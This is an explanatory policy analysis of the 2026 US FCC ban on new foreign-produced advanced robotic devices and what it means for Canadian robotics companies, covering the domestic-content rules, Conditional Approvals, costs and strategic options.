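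If the waiver applies to the ban, the Michigan version of the hypothetical robot could pass with its original 45 percent US content, but the Ontario version would still fail. Under the waiver, a company could in principle assemble a robot in the United States entirely from Chinese parts and still call it a domestic end product.

Morrison Foerster writes that the waiver removes the component requirement for products that qualify, and Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) says that the requirement is "generally waived" for them. Steptoe and Sidley describe the two-part test but don't mention a waiver.

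The first two firms' position has some support in the text. The robot determination refers to § 25.101(a), which contains the waiver. The definition in *25.003 Definitions* goes further and makes COTS status an alternative to meeting the content threshold.

But § 25.101(a) waives the requirement "for acquisitions of COTS items", and an acquisition in this regulation is a government purchase. A grocery chain's purchase of a warehouse robot is not an acquisition in that sense. A new model might also have trouble qualifying as a COTS item, because it cannot be sold in the United States in any quantity before it has an FCC authorization. Sales in Canada or Europe might count, but that is also an open question.

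The agencies' statements also suggest that the waiver does not apply. The Department of War's January summary for drones described both conditions and said that domestic components "must exceed 65 percent". The August revision for inverters restated both conditions without mentioning off-the-shelf products. K&L Gates reports that, under the robot FAQ, a device can qualify only if it meets the content threshold. None of these statements expressly rejects the waiver, and no official source settles whether it applies to robots.

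The FCC would probably enforce the content requirement. Most warehouse and household robots are commercial products, so a general waiver for them would remove most of the effect of a measure meant to reduce dependence on foreign supply chains. A company that wants to rely on the waiver should get an answer from FCC staff before it signs anything.

### Who does the calculation

The applicant has to apply the test and certify the result. In its January answers to frequently asked questions about drones, the FCC (2026) asked for certification "in good faith" and required no specific documents, but it reserved the power to act against false certifications. Its approach to robots will probably be similar.

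This makes filing easy but leaves the company responsible for any mistake. Morgan Lewis notes that manufacturers may need records of component costs and production sites that they never had to collect for FCC purposes. The company must also know who made each part and where, but a distributor's invoice may show only where the part was shipped from. If a robot has 66 percent US content, one wrongly classified battery could make the certification false.

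### How drones and routers differ

A Canadian company that designs its products at home and builds them in the United States is better off under the robot entry than under the router entry. According to Sidley, the router determination covered devices if "any major stage" of production took place abroad, including design and development. A router designed in Waterloo would therefore count as foreign even if an Ohio factory built it entirely from US parts.

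Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* explains that a robot designed by a non-US company may fall outside the ban if the company produces it in the United States. Where the robot was designed matters only if it falls under the ban and the company applies for an exception.

The drone entry initially gave companies less guidance because it did not define "produced in a foreign country." Its exception for domestic end products is also temporary, whereas for robots the domestic end product standard is part of the definition. A robot that meets the standard needs no exemption or decision by the department, but it still needs an ordinary FCC authorization.

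### American robots can fail too

Under the procurement rules, a product substantially transformed in the United States is a "U.S.-made end product", but it also needs enough US content to be a domestic end product. A robot can therefore be US-made under one procurement definition and foreign-produced under the ban. Morgan Lewis cautions companies against relying on customs origin or country-of-assembly labels for the same reason.

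Fenwick notes that American companies' robots must also meet the content requirement, which is a practical problem for the industry the ban is supposed to strengthen. The news outlet Semafor reported that many American robot makers still use Chinese components or do some assembly overseas, which could make their new models ineligible. Andrew Kang, chief executive of the robot-investment company RoboStrategy, told Semafor that the limits were "almost impossible to solve for in the short term".

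Canadian suppliers could lose business as those manufacturers adjust. An American company with 60 percent US content can pass by moving a little more than 5 percent of its component spending to US suppliers. Replacing a Canadian part with an American one raises its US content as much as replacing a Chinese part of the same price. Because Chinese parts are often cheaper, the company may well choose to replace the Canadian part.

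## How a company can win an exception

To win a Conditional Approval, a Canadian company must disclose its owners and suppliers to the US government and submit a plan to manufacture its robot in the United States. The Department of War approved the first robots, four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna, six weeks after the ban began. Husqvarna's promises in return are not public.

### From application to first sale

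The FCC's July notice opened the process to companies that produce robots in a foreign country, so an American company that builds its robots in Ontario can apply on the same terms as a Canadian one. The notice is less clear about a robot assembled in Michigan that counts as foreign-produced because it has too few US parts. Its maker can presumably apply too, since the National Security Determination lets the department clear any foreign-produced robot.

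According to Morgan Lewis, the applicant emails a machine-readable PDF to the FCC, but the Department of War reviews it. Fenwick tells applicants to expect follow-up questions from officials. If the department determines that the robot does not pose the risks that led to the ban, it sends that determination to the FCC, which exempts the robot from the Covered List. When the first robot approvals arrived in September, the FCC (2026) concluded that it was "required" to exempt those robots, as it had earlier concluded about adding foreign-made robots to the list.

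The approval makes the robot eligible for an equipment authorization, but the company must still put the robot through the usual radio tests and obtain the authorization before the first sale. An approval should also make later hardware changes easier, because the FCC's restrictions on modifying older robots apply only to equipment on the list.

Robot makers can seek approval only from the Department of War, while makers of drones, routers and power inverters can also apply to the Department of Homeland Security. The difference may be small in practice, since an August 21 notice from the FCC (2026) attributed the drone and router approvals up to that point to the Department of War.

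The department has to consider both risks behind the ban: cybersecurity and dependence on foreign supply. Steptoe reports that the department also assesses the applicant's commitment to US manufacturing. A Canadian company's robot could be impossible to hack and still leave the US dependent on foreign supply, because it would come from a foreign factory. The manufacturing plan is the part of the application that addresses this dependence.

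### What the applicant must disclose

Morgan Lewis gives the fullest account of the government's guidance for applicants. A company must describe its whole ownership structure, including parents, subsidiaries, affiliates and joint ventures, and identify every beneficial owner with at least 5 percent of its equity. It must also give the nationality and country of residence of its directors and senior executives.

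The applicant must report any ownership, influence, financing or material support from a foreign government. The Canadian government counts as foreign, so a company with a federal research grant or an investment from a public development bank should expect to report it. According to Morgan Lewis, such support does not automatically disqualify the company.

The supply-chain section probably takes more work. It requires a detailed bill of materials (a list of the robot's parts) and the country of origin of every component. The company must also state where it designed the robot, where it manufactures, assembles and tests it, and where the onboard software and firmware come from. It must identify who owns the intellectual property and who is responsible for software updates.

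Software therefore matters more here than in the domestic content test, because the department will see where it comes from and can consider it. This may help a company that writes its own code in Canada, while one that buys motor controllers with Chinese firmware will have more to explain.

The applicant must also calculate how much of its supply chain lies in each country, by value and by production volume. By value, the hypothetical $20,000 robot in the previous section is 45 percent American, 35 percent Canadian and 20 percent Chinese. If all its motors come from one Chinese factory, the company must say so and explain what it would do if that factory stopped supplying them.

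### The US manufacturing plan

The applicant must explain why it does not already make the robot in the United States, why it chose foreign suppliers and whether alternatives exist. Many Canadian companies do not make their robots in the United States because their founders and engineers live in Canada. The FCC does not indicate in its notices which answers the department accepts.

The company must then submit "a detailed, time-bound plan" (quoted in Smith) to establish or expand US manufacturing of the robot. The plan describes the company's existing US operations, including its facilities, its staff and the percentage of components it assembles there. It also sets out committed and planned investment over the next one to five years, how the company will finance it, expected hires, added square footage and milestone dates.

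A named person or office must carry out the plan and report progress to the department every quarter. A company that applies for an extension, or already holds an approval for another product, must also account for its progress on its earlier promises.

Morgan Lewis mentions no minimum for investment, jobs or share of production. The department can therefore adjust its expectations to the applicant's size, but a company can't know beforehand how much is enough.

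### The deadline and the penalties

Applications are due by January 1, 2028, after which the process closes to new applicants, according to Sidley. A Canadian company with a new robot would then have to turn it into a domestic end product or stay out of the private market. The agencies could extend the deadline. In July 2026 they extended two drone exemptions from January 2027 to January 2028.

The deadline makes the breadth of an approval important. The department can approve a single robot or a whole class, such as, in Steptoe's example, robots made by a specified company. An approval for one named model would not cover a successor finished in 2029, but an approval for all of the company's warehouse robots might. A company that plans several generations of a robot should ask for a class approval before the deadline.

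A corporate officer must certify that the application is complete and accurate, and the company must promptly disclose any material change. Missing information can delay the application or lead to its refusal. The ban still applies while the department considers the application, and the guidance sets no deadline for a decision. The decision is final, although the department may later adjust it at its discretion.

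A company that knowingly violates the terms of its approval, or materially misrepresents facts to the government, loses the approval and may not apply again. The rule for drones is stricter in one respect, because under a July 2026 determination, failing to follow the manufacturing plan is enough to end an approval and return the drone to the Covered List. A robot startup that misses a hiring target because an investor withdraws could argue that it did not knowingly violate its terms, but it would be safer to tell the department as soon as it expects to miss the target.

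### Whether production can stay in Canada

Smith asked the FCC whether a company could get a Conditional Approval without moving operations to the United States. The FCC did not respond, but the application rules partly cover this.

A company can apply and win the department's approval while its robots are still made abroad. Morgan Lewis describes the process as a transition that lets approved producers keep receiving FCC authorizations while they bring manufacturing to the United States.

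A company that plans never to manufacture in the United States has a much weaker case. *Covered List Roundup* states that an applicant must commit to a plan to bring production to the United States, called an onshoring plan. The FCC's July notice makes no exception for companies in allied countries.

A company can plan to "establish or expand" US manufacturing and still keep its factory at home. A Canadian company could keep its Ontario line for customers in Canada and Europe and open a second line in the United States for American orders. It could begin with final assembly there and buy more US parts later.

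It is unclear whether the plan must end with a robot that qualifies as a domestic end product. If it doesn't have to, the company might be able to keep making motors or control boards in Canada indefinitely and shipping them to its American assembly line. The guidance includes a question about the percentage of components the company assembles in the United States, so the department evidently wants to know how much of the work takes place there.

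The department can also exempt a category of products without asking each company for a plan. It did this for toy drones in June 2026. The robot determination allows the same for "a class" of robots, and its wording does not rule out a class defined by country, such as robots made in Canada. But as of September 9, the robot entry had no category exemption, and none of the category exemptions for drones had singled out an allied country.

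### The first robots approved

The FCC's September 9 notice lists four Husqvarna "robotic platforms", the 305v IQ, 310v IQ, 420v IQ and 440v IQ. Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* identifies them as lawn mowers and says the approval covers only those products. Husqvarna's other new models would need their own approval.

The approval came 43 days after the listing. The notice does not give Husqvarna's application date, but the process for robots opened on July 28, so the formal review cannot have started before then.

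In February, Husqvarna (2026) described its new range of camera-guided mowers as "made in Europe". The FCC notice does not specify where the company makes the four approved models, but they needed approval only because they were foreign-produced. A manufacturer from an allied country can therefore get an exception while still producing abroad, which is encouraging for Canadian companies.

The approval gives much less information about what a company must promise. The FCC's notice contains neither Husqvarna's application nor its manufacturing plan. *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* (2026), a Wiley alert from March, reported that the agency had not released details of the first successful applications for drones either. Husqvarna may have committed to a new American factory or to something much smaller, so a Canadian applicant cannot use the case to decide how much to offer.

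A lawn mower may also be an easier case than many Canadian products because it works in a garden, even if it has a camera and a network connection. A robot that inspects power stations or maps the inside of a factory could give an attacker more valuable information, so the department may examine it more closely.

The FCC's list gives no end date for Husqvarna's approval. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, also describes approvals for robots and inverters as indefinite, unlike those for routers. But the guidance provides for extensions, which suggests the department may also set fixed terms. The first drone approvals were due to expire on December 31, 2026, until the department removed that date in July.

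Husqvarna was the only robot maker on the list on September 9, so no Canadian company had approval for a ground robot by then. The list omits pending applications, so it does not show whether any Canadian company had applied.

### What the record for drones and routers suggests

The same FCC list dates the approvals for drones and routers, which had been on the Covered List for longer.

| Product | Date of listing | First approval | Days between | Companies approved by September 9, 2026 | How long approvals last |
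|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and critical components | December 22, 2025 | March 17, 2026 | 85 | 18 | No end date if the company follows its plan |
| Consumer routers | March 23, 2026 | April 14, 2026 | 22 | 21 | About 18 months |
| Advanced robotic devices | July 28, 2026 | September 9, 2026 | 43 | 1 | No end date listed |

On average, about two drone makers and four router makers a month received their first approval. The number of router makers receiving one fell from seven in July to two in August, and the number of drone makers fell from five in June to two in July and one in August. On September 9, robots had been listed for 43 days. Three router makers and no drone makers had an approval 43 days after their own products were listed.

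Companies do therefore win exceptions. But these counts don't show how often applications succeed, because the FCC's list contains only approvals. The eighteen drone makers could be most of those that applied or a small fraction. The list also omits application dates, so it doesn't show how long each company waited.

Many successful applicants are foreign. About half of the approved router makers are Taiwanese companies or their American subsidiaries, and the approved drone makers include Air6 System of Austria, ABZ Innovation of Hungary and Verity of Switzerland. The department approved Verity's indoor drone in May. It tracks inventory in warehouses, where many Canadian ground robots also work.

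A company can also widen its approval from specific models to a whole class. The networking company Calix received approval for one router on May 6, four more on June 1 and two whole classes of routers on July 24. Sagemcom, a French manufacturer, went from approval for five named models to approval for a class in seven weeks. A Canadian company could apply for its most urgent model first and request a class approval later, as long as it makes that request before the 2028 deadline.

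Small robot makers may still find exceptions harder to win than the router approvals suggest. American telephone and cable companies supply several of the approved routers to their customers. Arcadyan's approval, for example, lists equipment for T-Mobile, AT&T and Verizon. Blocking new versions of such products would have inconvenienced millions of Americans and some powerful companies. Few Canadian robot startups have customers who would lose as much if an exception were denied.

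### A waiver for robots already in use

Intel did have that much at stake, and it requested a waiver instead. In October, *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban* (Hess, 2026) reported Intel's concern that its machines would not receive equipment updates, which could hinder its US semiconductor production. Two days later, the FCC granted a one-year waiver to prevent "potential disruptions" in domestic chip manufacturing for Intel's customers, according to *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (Reuters, 2026).

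This appears to be the waiver that *Covered List Roundup* describes as the first to allow hardware changes to a previously authorized robot. The FCC's engineering office grants such waivers without a determination from the Department of War. The waivers keep older models usable but do not allow new models into the country.

Intel seems to have requested its waiver as the user of the machines. So if a supplier stops making a part for an authorized Canadian robot, the manufacturer's largest American customer may have a better chance of getting a waiver than the manufacturer. The customer can explain what would stop working in its own factory, and the FCC has accepted this kind of argument.

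### What an approval costs a startup

Some of the work is much the same for a company of 20 people as for one of 20,000. Both must trace every component, describe their owners, answer officials' questions and report each quarter. A large manufacturer usually has lawyers and purchasing staff who already keep many of these records. At a startup, the people designing the robot would often have to assemble them.

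The manufacturing plan widens the gap. If the hypothetical Ontario company that sells ten warehouse robots a month in the United States commits $5 million to American production, the cost is about $8,300 per robot over five years of sales, or 600 robots. A mower manufacturer that sells 20,000 machines a year could spend ten times as much, and the cost over the same period would be $500 per mower.

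A small company could reduce the investment by paying an American contract manufacturer to build its robots. The guidance includes questions about facilities, hiring and capital spending, so the department might consider this a weak commitment. Morgan Lewis's summary does not address contract manufacturing.

TP7 AI Robotics, a startup that Smith describes, would face several of these problems. It was incorporated in 2024 and grew out of research backed by the chipmaker Nvidia and a Vancouver startup program. It was beginning pilot programs in US factories when the ban arrived, and its robots had no FCC authorization. It has a laboratory in Boston but does not make its robots there. It buys much of its hardware overseas, including from China, and its co-founder Hadley Fox told Smith that changing suppliers would be costly.

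TP7 could cite the Boston laboratory in its application as an existing American operation. It would also have to explain its use of Chinese parts, say whether alternatives exist and show how it would pay for American production. Any alternatives may be too expensive for the company. Fox said that TP7 could not match its Chinese suppliers' prices "at the moment".

Small companies can win exceptions, and the approved drone makers include young businesses such as Blueflite and Parallel Flight Technologies. But both are American, so promising to expand production in the United States is probably easier for them than for a company whose whole staff is in Canada.

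Financing may be the hardest part for a startup without American sales. Investors will hesitate to fund a US factory for a robot that the company is not allowed to sell there, but before allowing sales, the department wants to know how the company will pay for the factory. The startup could raise money on the condition that the department approves the robot, so that investors risk little if it refuses. The department would then have to decide whether conditional funding is firm enough to support the plan.

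## How exposed Canadian companies are and what they can do

The ban affects some Canadian robotics companies much more than others. A startup whose first mobile robot has no FCC authorization immediately loses its private American customers, while a company that makes fixed arms or grippers loses little directly. There is no reliable figure for how much the industry earns in the United States, so the August warnings are based mostly on what executives told reporters.

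### The August warnings

Ryan Gariepy chairs the Canadian Robotics Council, a nonprofit in Toronto, and co-founded Clearpath Robotics, an Ontario maker of mobile robots. He told Smith that the ban "will make it harder for a company in Canada to scale" unless Canadians adopt more robots themselves.

Gariepy was already asking for more Canadian demand before the ban. *Is Canada building enough robots?* (2026), a July 27 newsletter from the technology news site BetaKit, quoted him as saying that Canada had the talent but lacked "the policies to turn that into real outcomes". His warning may still be right, but it also supports his existing campaign for government action.

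Jayson Myers, who heads the industry-led advanced manufacturing group Next Generation Manufacturing Canada (NGen), called the ban "really worrying." He said Canada's most innovative companies see the United States as their major market and base their growth plans on it. His concern is mainly about future sales. Companies may keep selling models the FCC has already authorized, so their revenue can stay level even if they can no longer grow as planned.

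Hadley Fox, whose startup TP7 AI Robotics has unauthorized robots and Chinese hardware, had expected the Trump administration to extend its protectionist policies to robots eventually, but in August he was still exploring how to change the company's supply chain. Matthew Lowe, whose Calgary company ZeroKey sells robotics technology to large manufacturers, discussed harm to American factories but not his own sales.

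Global News reported similar warnings from companies on August 8. The file name of its main photograph includes the name Sébastien Méthot, who is probably the chief executive of the Montreal company Windo. According to *Sébastien Méthot*, a speaker profile from the startup conference Startupfest, Windo's window-cleaning rig combines drones, a purified-water sprayer, software and training, and customers use it in Canada, the United States, Europe and Mexico.

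If this is the right Méthot, the separate drone listing probably matters more to his company than the July robot ban. Simpson Thacher's *The Federal Communications Commission Bans Foreign-Made Drones and Drone Components* (2026), a law firm alert, warned in January that the FCC might later restrict drones it had already authorized, and the FCC's July proposal on "military-grade" drones would do so. A cleaning drone could meet the proposal's criteria because of its weight, even if purified water doesn't count as a substance similar to pesticides.

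### What the industry earns abroad

According to the University of Toronto Robotics Institute's *New report and ecosystem data from the Canadian Robotics Council*, 58 percent of Canadian robotics firms export, and 42 percent had started within the previous ten years. This is the best export figure available, and it comes from data commissioned by a federal department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada.

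The 58 percent is a share of firms, not revenue. A firm that sells one robot a year in Buffalo counts the same as one that earns nearly all its money abroad. The figure also combines every export market and every kind of robot, including fixed arms, so it can't show how much revenue the ban threatens.

Two other sources give more specific numbers but less evidence for them. SVRC, a robotics information site, states that Canadian companies "routinely" earn more than half their revenue from American customers, but cites no source. An unsigned article, *Canadian robotics automation manufacturers*, claims that the cleaning-robot company Avidbots has deployed only 15 percent of its units in Canada and sells the rest mainly in the United States. It gives no primary source either.

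The industry's size is also unclear. SVRC's *State of Robotics Canada 2026* (2026) values the Canadian robotics market at $1.38 billion, up 13 percent in a year, but doesn't show its method. Such estimates usually measure what a country's buyers spend, including on imports, rather than what its manufacturers earn. A figure for one company gives a better sense of scale. In 2023, Robotics 24/7's *Rockwell Automation Agrees to Acquire Clearpath Robotics, OTTO Motors* relayed a report that Rockwell expected Clearpath to bring in about $90 million the following year.

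The claim that the United States is the industry's "largest market" therefore rests on company statements. It is still plausible, because the United States is next door and has a far larger economy. The University of Toronto's *Canadian Robotics Council report charts a path to growth for the sector* also explains that low robot adoption at home led Canadian companies to focus on exports. The claim is also modest, since a country can be an industry's largest market while buying only 30 percent of its output.

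Even a reliable figure for American sales would overstate the immediate loss, because the ban blocks only some of them. A company could estimate its own exposure this way:

Revenue at risk = US share of revenue × share of US sales from covered robots × share of those sales from models without authorization

Suppose a company earns 60 percent of its revenue in the United States, all from mobile robots, and had expected a new, unauthorized model to bring in a quarter of those sales next year. The ban puts 15 percent of its revenue at risk. That share rises toward 60 percent as its older models become obsolete. A company that earns 80 percent of its revenue in the United States, but only 5 percent of that from new mobile robots, has 4 percent at risk. (Sales to federal agencies would reduce both figures, because the ban doesn't apply to them.)

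### Which companies have most to lose

TP7 is the clearest example of a highly exposed company because it has no authorized robot to sell while it looks for a way around the ban. Other young companies may be in the same position if their first product is a mobile robot. The number of such companies is unknown because the figure for recently founded firms also includes makers of software, robotic arms and parts.

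Avidbots probably has more time. The Business Development Bank of Canada's *Avidbots* describes the company's main product, Neo, as an autonomous, connected robot that scrubs floors in airports, warehouses and shopping malls. The ban covers this kind of machine. If the FCC authorized the current model before July 28, Avidbots can keep selling it, but a successor built in Canada would need an exception.

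Avidbots also has customers in more than a dozen countries, so it can build on an existing export business. If it applied for a Conditional Approval, it would probably have to report any investment by BDC, because the Canadian government owns the bank.

Clearpath and its industrial division, OTTO Motors, are in a better position because Rockwell Automation, the American company that acquired them in 2023, also builds some of their robots in the United States. American ownership does not exempt the robots they build in Ontario. According to Rockwell's *First Autonomous Mobile Robots Roll Off the Line* (2025), the company now assembles two models, the OTTO 600 and OTTO 1200, at its Milwaukee headquarters. It announced the first finished robots on October 30, 2025, nine months before the ban, and said that production in Ontario would continue.

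The Milwaukee line may meet the requirement that a robot be manufactured in the United States. But Rockwell's announcement doesn't break down the robots' parts, so it doesn't show whether they have enough US content.

Canada also has a group of companies whose products are largely outside the ban:

- Mecademic designs and makes small industrial arms in Montreal, according to Plant Automation Technology's *Mecademic Robotics*. Fixed arms are exempt.
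- Robotiq of Quebec City sells grippers and sensors for robots, according to Robohub's *Samuel Bouchard*. The robot listing does not cover parts sold on their own.
- Vention of Montreal sells factory equipment that combines modular hardware with computers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robotics supplier to Hershey, 3M says Trump's new tariffs miss the mark* (2025) names two of its large American customers. The ban would not apply to equipment that stays in one place.
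- Kinova makes lightweight and assistive arms, according to SVRC. Its assistive arms may also be exempt as medical devices.

These companies can still lose sales indirectly. American robot makers may replace Canadian grippers to pass the content test, and foreign robot makers that lose American sales will buy fewer Canadian grippers.

American buyers may become more cautious about all foreign robots, including exempt ones. Evan Beard is chief executive of Standard Bots, an American company that makes industrial arms with a heavily American supply chain. He said he was up late on the night of the ban taking calls from prospective customers, according to Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots also hits US firms*. One competitor's account of one night is weak evidence, but a company such as Mecademic should probably prepare to explain to customers that the ban does not cover its arms.

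### Building in the United States or licensing the design

Moving final production to the United States and using enough American parts is the most complete solution, because the robot then needs no exception. Encouraging such moves also seems to be a purpose of the ban. One person interviewed by the trade publication Manufacturing Dive first thought the ban was about cybersecurity, but concluded that it was also meant to draw foreign suppliers' production into the United States, and he thought it could work.

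Few Canadian companies could follow Rockwell's example. Rockwell has about 27,000 employees and already owned the Milwaukee site, where it set aside 25,000 square feet for the robots. It was also investing $2 billion in its plants, digital systems and workforce. A startup would have to find a building, hire a production team and raise the money, possibly before it had any American revenue.

Robotics companies can raise money more easily in the United States. Manufacturing Dive reports that US-headquartered companies received 52 percent of the $9.4 billion in venture capital invested in robotics worldwide last year, or about $4.9 billion. The investment firms on a new committee of the Canadian Robotics Council have put more than $150 million into Canadian robotics companies over the years, according to BetaKit's *Canadian Robotics Council creates committee to boost investment in domestic robots*.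 A founder who needs an American factory to sell the product and American investors to pay for it has two reasons to move the whole company to the United States.

Licensing is a cheaper way to produce in the United States. A Canadian company gives an American manufacturer the right to build its robot and collects a royalty on each sale. The ban does not block a robot for being designed in Canada.

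The hypothetical Ontario company sells ten warehouse robots a month in the United States. Suppose it charges $40,000 for a robot that costs $28,000 to build, including $20,000 of components. It could open a production line in Michigan for $5 million, which is $1 million a year over five years. Replacing its Chinese parts with American ones would add $2,000 to the cost of each robot and raise US content to 68 percent. Alternatively, it could license the design for 8 percent of the sale price.

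| Choice | Earnings per robot | Yearly earnings at 120 robots | Yearly earnings at 600 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export from Ontario, as before the ban | $12,000 | $1.44 million | $7.2 million |
| Build in Michigan | $10,000 before the cost of the line | $200,000 | $5 million |
| License the design | $3,200 | $384,000 | $1.92 million |

At 120 robots a year, licensing earns more than building, though both earn far less than exporting did. Building earns more than licensing above about 147 robots a year, so the decision depends on how fast the company expects to grow. It depends just as much on the cost of the production line. If a contract manufacturer could set up the line for $2 million, building would earn more from about 59 robots a year.

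These figures leave out several risks. From 2029, the Michigan robot would need still more American parts to pass the content test. A licensee might sell fewer robots than the Canadian company did, because it has other products to promote. It would also learn how to build the robot and could later become a competitor. A careful contract would limit the license to the United States, set a minimum yearly royalty and keep the software under the Canadian company's control.

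The two choices affect Canadian factory work similarly, since American production replaces exports from Ontario either way. Engineering and ownership can stay in Canada in both cases. Gariepy told BetaKit in the spring that the Council's investment committee wanted "as much of the financial returns as possible" to stay in the country. A licensing deal could achieve that without creating any Canadian manufacturing jobs.

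### Changing suppliers

New suppliers alone won't get a Canadian-built robot past the ban, but they may strengthen an application for a Conditional Approval.

Fox told Smith the change would be difficult because Chinese suppliers, many of which moved into robotics from electric vehicles, are fast as well as cheap. Speed matters to a startup that is still changing its design. If a new motor takes eight weeks to arrive instead of two, the company can test far fewer versions in a year.

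For the hypothetical company, an extra $2,000 in parts per robot comes to $240,000 a year on its American sales. It might recover some of that by raising prices, because its American competitors face the same problem. Semafor expects the ban to raise the cost of making and selling robots in the United States because Chinese hardware is so cheap.

That protection applies only in the United States; in Europe, the same company would compete with Chinese robots that still use the cheaper parts. It could build one version for the United States and another for everywhere else, but it would order fewer of each part, test both designs and stock spares for each. Changing suppliers therefore makes most sense for a company that has already decided to build in the United States or apply for an exception.

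### Selling existing models and finding other markets

For a company that has authorized models, the cheapest option is to keep selling them. This requires no new factory, and the revenue can pay for an application before the January 2028 deadline. But the option is temporary, and it isn't available to a company like TP7 that has no authorized model.

Selling elsewhere takes longer because a company has to meet each new country's safety rules, find distributors and arrange local repairs, since a warehouse can't wait weeks for a technician from Ontario. Companies with customers on several continents have already done some of this work.

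Canadian companies may also face more competition. The market research firm IDC expects Chinese manufacturers to send robots to Europe instead of the US (Koetsier, 2026, *FCC Robot Ban Cuts US Humanoid Robot Revenue 58%*). About 95 percent of humanoid robots come from China, and IDC forecasts that the restrictions could reduce US revenue from humanoid robots by more than half (Ganglani, 2026, *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%*).

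The forecast concerns humanoids, which few established Canadian companies sell. But the same thing could happen with warehouse and cleaning robots, because the ban also blocks new Chinese models of those. A Canadian company that turned to Europe to replace American sales would then compete with larger Chinese companies doing the same.

### Relying on Canadian customers

Only 2 percent of Canadian companies use robots, according to a 2024 Statistics Canada report cited by BetaKit. These companies account for 7.5 percent of jobs and 11.5 percent of sales, so they sell about 60 percent more per job than the rest. Robots may not be the cause, since large and successful companies can more easily afford them.

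The University of Toronto Robotics Institute reports that Canada ranks 18th among peer nations in robot adoption. One reason it gives is that small manufacturers have few local examples to learn from, so many don't understand the basics of what a robot could do for them. The Council recommended a library of successful projects and incentives for training and new equipment.

Low adoption leaves a lot of room for growth, but Canadian demand would have to grow very large to replace American demand. A company that sells half its robots in the United States and a quarter in Canada would have to triple its Canadian sales to replace its American ones. Even a generous government program would need years to produce that many customers, most of whom have never bought a robot.

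The Council has asked for such a program for some time. Kronfli's *Robotics skills-training can tackle productivity crisis* describes its 2024 call for a national robotics strategy based on adoption and training. According to EMSNow's *What is Canada's level of robotics readiness?*, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom have national plans for robots or smart machines, and the lack of one is a major difference between Canada and most of the leading countries. By July 2026, the federal government had named manufacturing and robotics in its AI strategy as an area where Canada could lead, but *Is Canada building enough robots?* reports that most of its AI spending had gone to computing infrastructure and software.

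After the ban, Gariepy proposed that Canada try to compete with the United States in using robots as well as developing them. He told Smith that Canadians should adopt the most advanced technology, wherever it comes from. American companies can no longer buy new foreign models freely, but Canadians can still get "the best robots in the world, from everybody". Canadian robot makers could then measure their products against the best.

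The proposal would help companies that use robots. A Canadian car-parts factory could buy a new Chinese or European warehouse robot that its competitor in Ohio can't get. The proposal would also give work to Canadian companies that install, repair and write software for robots. Canadian factories are already trying foreign machines. The Logic, the business news site that published Smith's article, has reported that Toyota is bringing humanoid robots from the American company Agility to a Canadian factory.

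Canadian robot makers would benefit less. At home, they would compete with Chinese prices that Fox says TP7 can't match, and they would have fewer American sales to cover their development costs. Chinese manufacturers that can't launch new models in the United States would also have more reason to pursue Canadian customers. Gariepy argues that this competition would improve Canadian products. It might, but startups would have to survive long enough to improve, and competition wouldn't provide the extra customers he says Canadian companies need to grow.

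The government could handle the two aims separately by helping private companies buy any robot they choose and giving Canadian products preference in its own purchases. In July, Gariepy also asked for easier direct procurement and help for small businesses that want to adopt robots.

Some Canadian policy is already beginning to limit which countries technology can come from. In June, Ontario announced that it would stop buying Chinese drones for government use and would gradually replace those it owned with drones from Canada or approved jurisdictions, according to Drone News Africa (2026). It also immediately barred Chinese drones from highly sensitive provincial police operations. The policy does not cover ground robots or private buyers, but a similar rule for robots would narrow Gariepy's proposal considerably.

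Canada could copy the American ban. iPhone in Canada's *The US Just Banned New Chinese Robot Vacuums and Mowers* (2026) raised this possibility two days after the July listing. If Canada barred only Chinese robots, Canadian robot makers would gain some protection at home, but Canadian factories would lose the advantage that Gariepy wants them to use.

### What governments and industry have done since August

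As of early December 2026, neither Canada's federal government nor any province was known to have responded officially to the ban. There was no public request for an exemption and no support program for affected companies, though federal officials may have raised the matter privately with Washington.

Several Canadian measures that look relevant came before the ban, and none is a response to the loss of American sales. The Council announced its investment committee in the spring, Ontario acted on drones in June, and the federal AI strategy was public by July 27.

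The Council and NGen have spoken publicly about the danger, but neither appears to have announced a plan to deal with it. The investment committee, whose members include BDC and Royal Bank of Canada's securities business, could help. One of its priorities is to match entrepreneurs with supply chains and specialized financing, and a startup that needs American parts or a US production line needs both. Using public money would be awkward, though, because BDC would be helping a Canadian company create factory jobs in Michigan.

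The Canadian government could ask the Department of War to exempt Canadian-made robots as a class, which no single company can easily do. An exemption could spare dozens of small companies from having to promise to open factories in the United States. The department would first have to accept that dependence on Canadian factories poses no unacceptable risk.

### Losses so far

TP7's loss is the best documented. Since July 28, it has been unable to sell its robots to private American customers without an exception. Any other Canadian company with a new mobile robot and no authorization lost the same access that day.

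The larger losses are still only feared. No public report through early December identified a Canadian robotics company that had closed, laid off workers or moved to the United States because of the ban. Rockwell's Milwaukee line isn't an example of such a move, because it opened before the ban and Rockwell kept its Ontario factories.

The lack of reported losses is only weak evidence that companies are coping. Startups rarely announce that a customer or investor has lost interest. Companies with authorized models can also keep selling them for now, so their losses would appear gradually. The first signs would probably be smaller funding rounds and new products that launch in Europe but not in the United States. American sales would then decline in 2027 and 2028, as customers began to find the older models outdated.

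## Whether the security case applies to robots from Canada

A Canadian robot can pose both risks behind the ban, but usually for reasons that have little to do with Canada. It may depend on Chinese motors, or its software may have the kind of flaw that researchers find in robots from many countries. Treating it like a Chinese robot makes more sense for building up American manufacturing than for stopping spying.

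### The two risks and the evidence for them

The first risk in the National Security Determination is dependence on foreign supply. A few countries increasingly dominate the manufacture of advanced robots and their critical parts, such as actuators, batteries and sensors, according to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters to protect US AI*. Some of those countries have disrupted US supply chains during political disputes, and the agencies fear they could do so again whenever they choose.

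The second risk is hacking and surveillance. A mobile robot may carry cameras, microphones and laser scanners through a home or factory while connected to a network. Someone who gained access could map the building, watch the people in it or take control of the robot. The agencies also pointed out that some foreign jurisdictions forbid companies to tell customers about security flaws, which could let a government exploit them.

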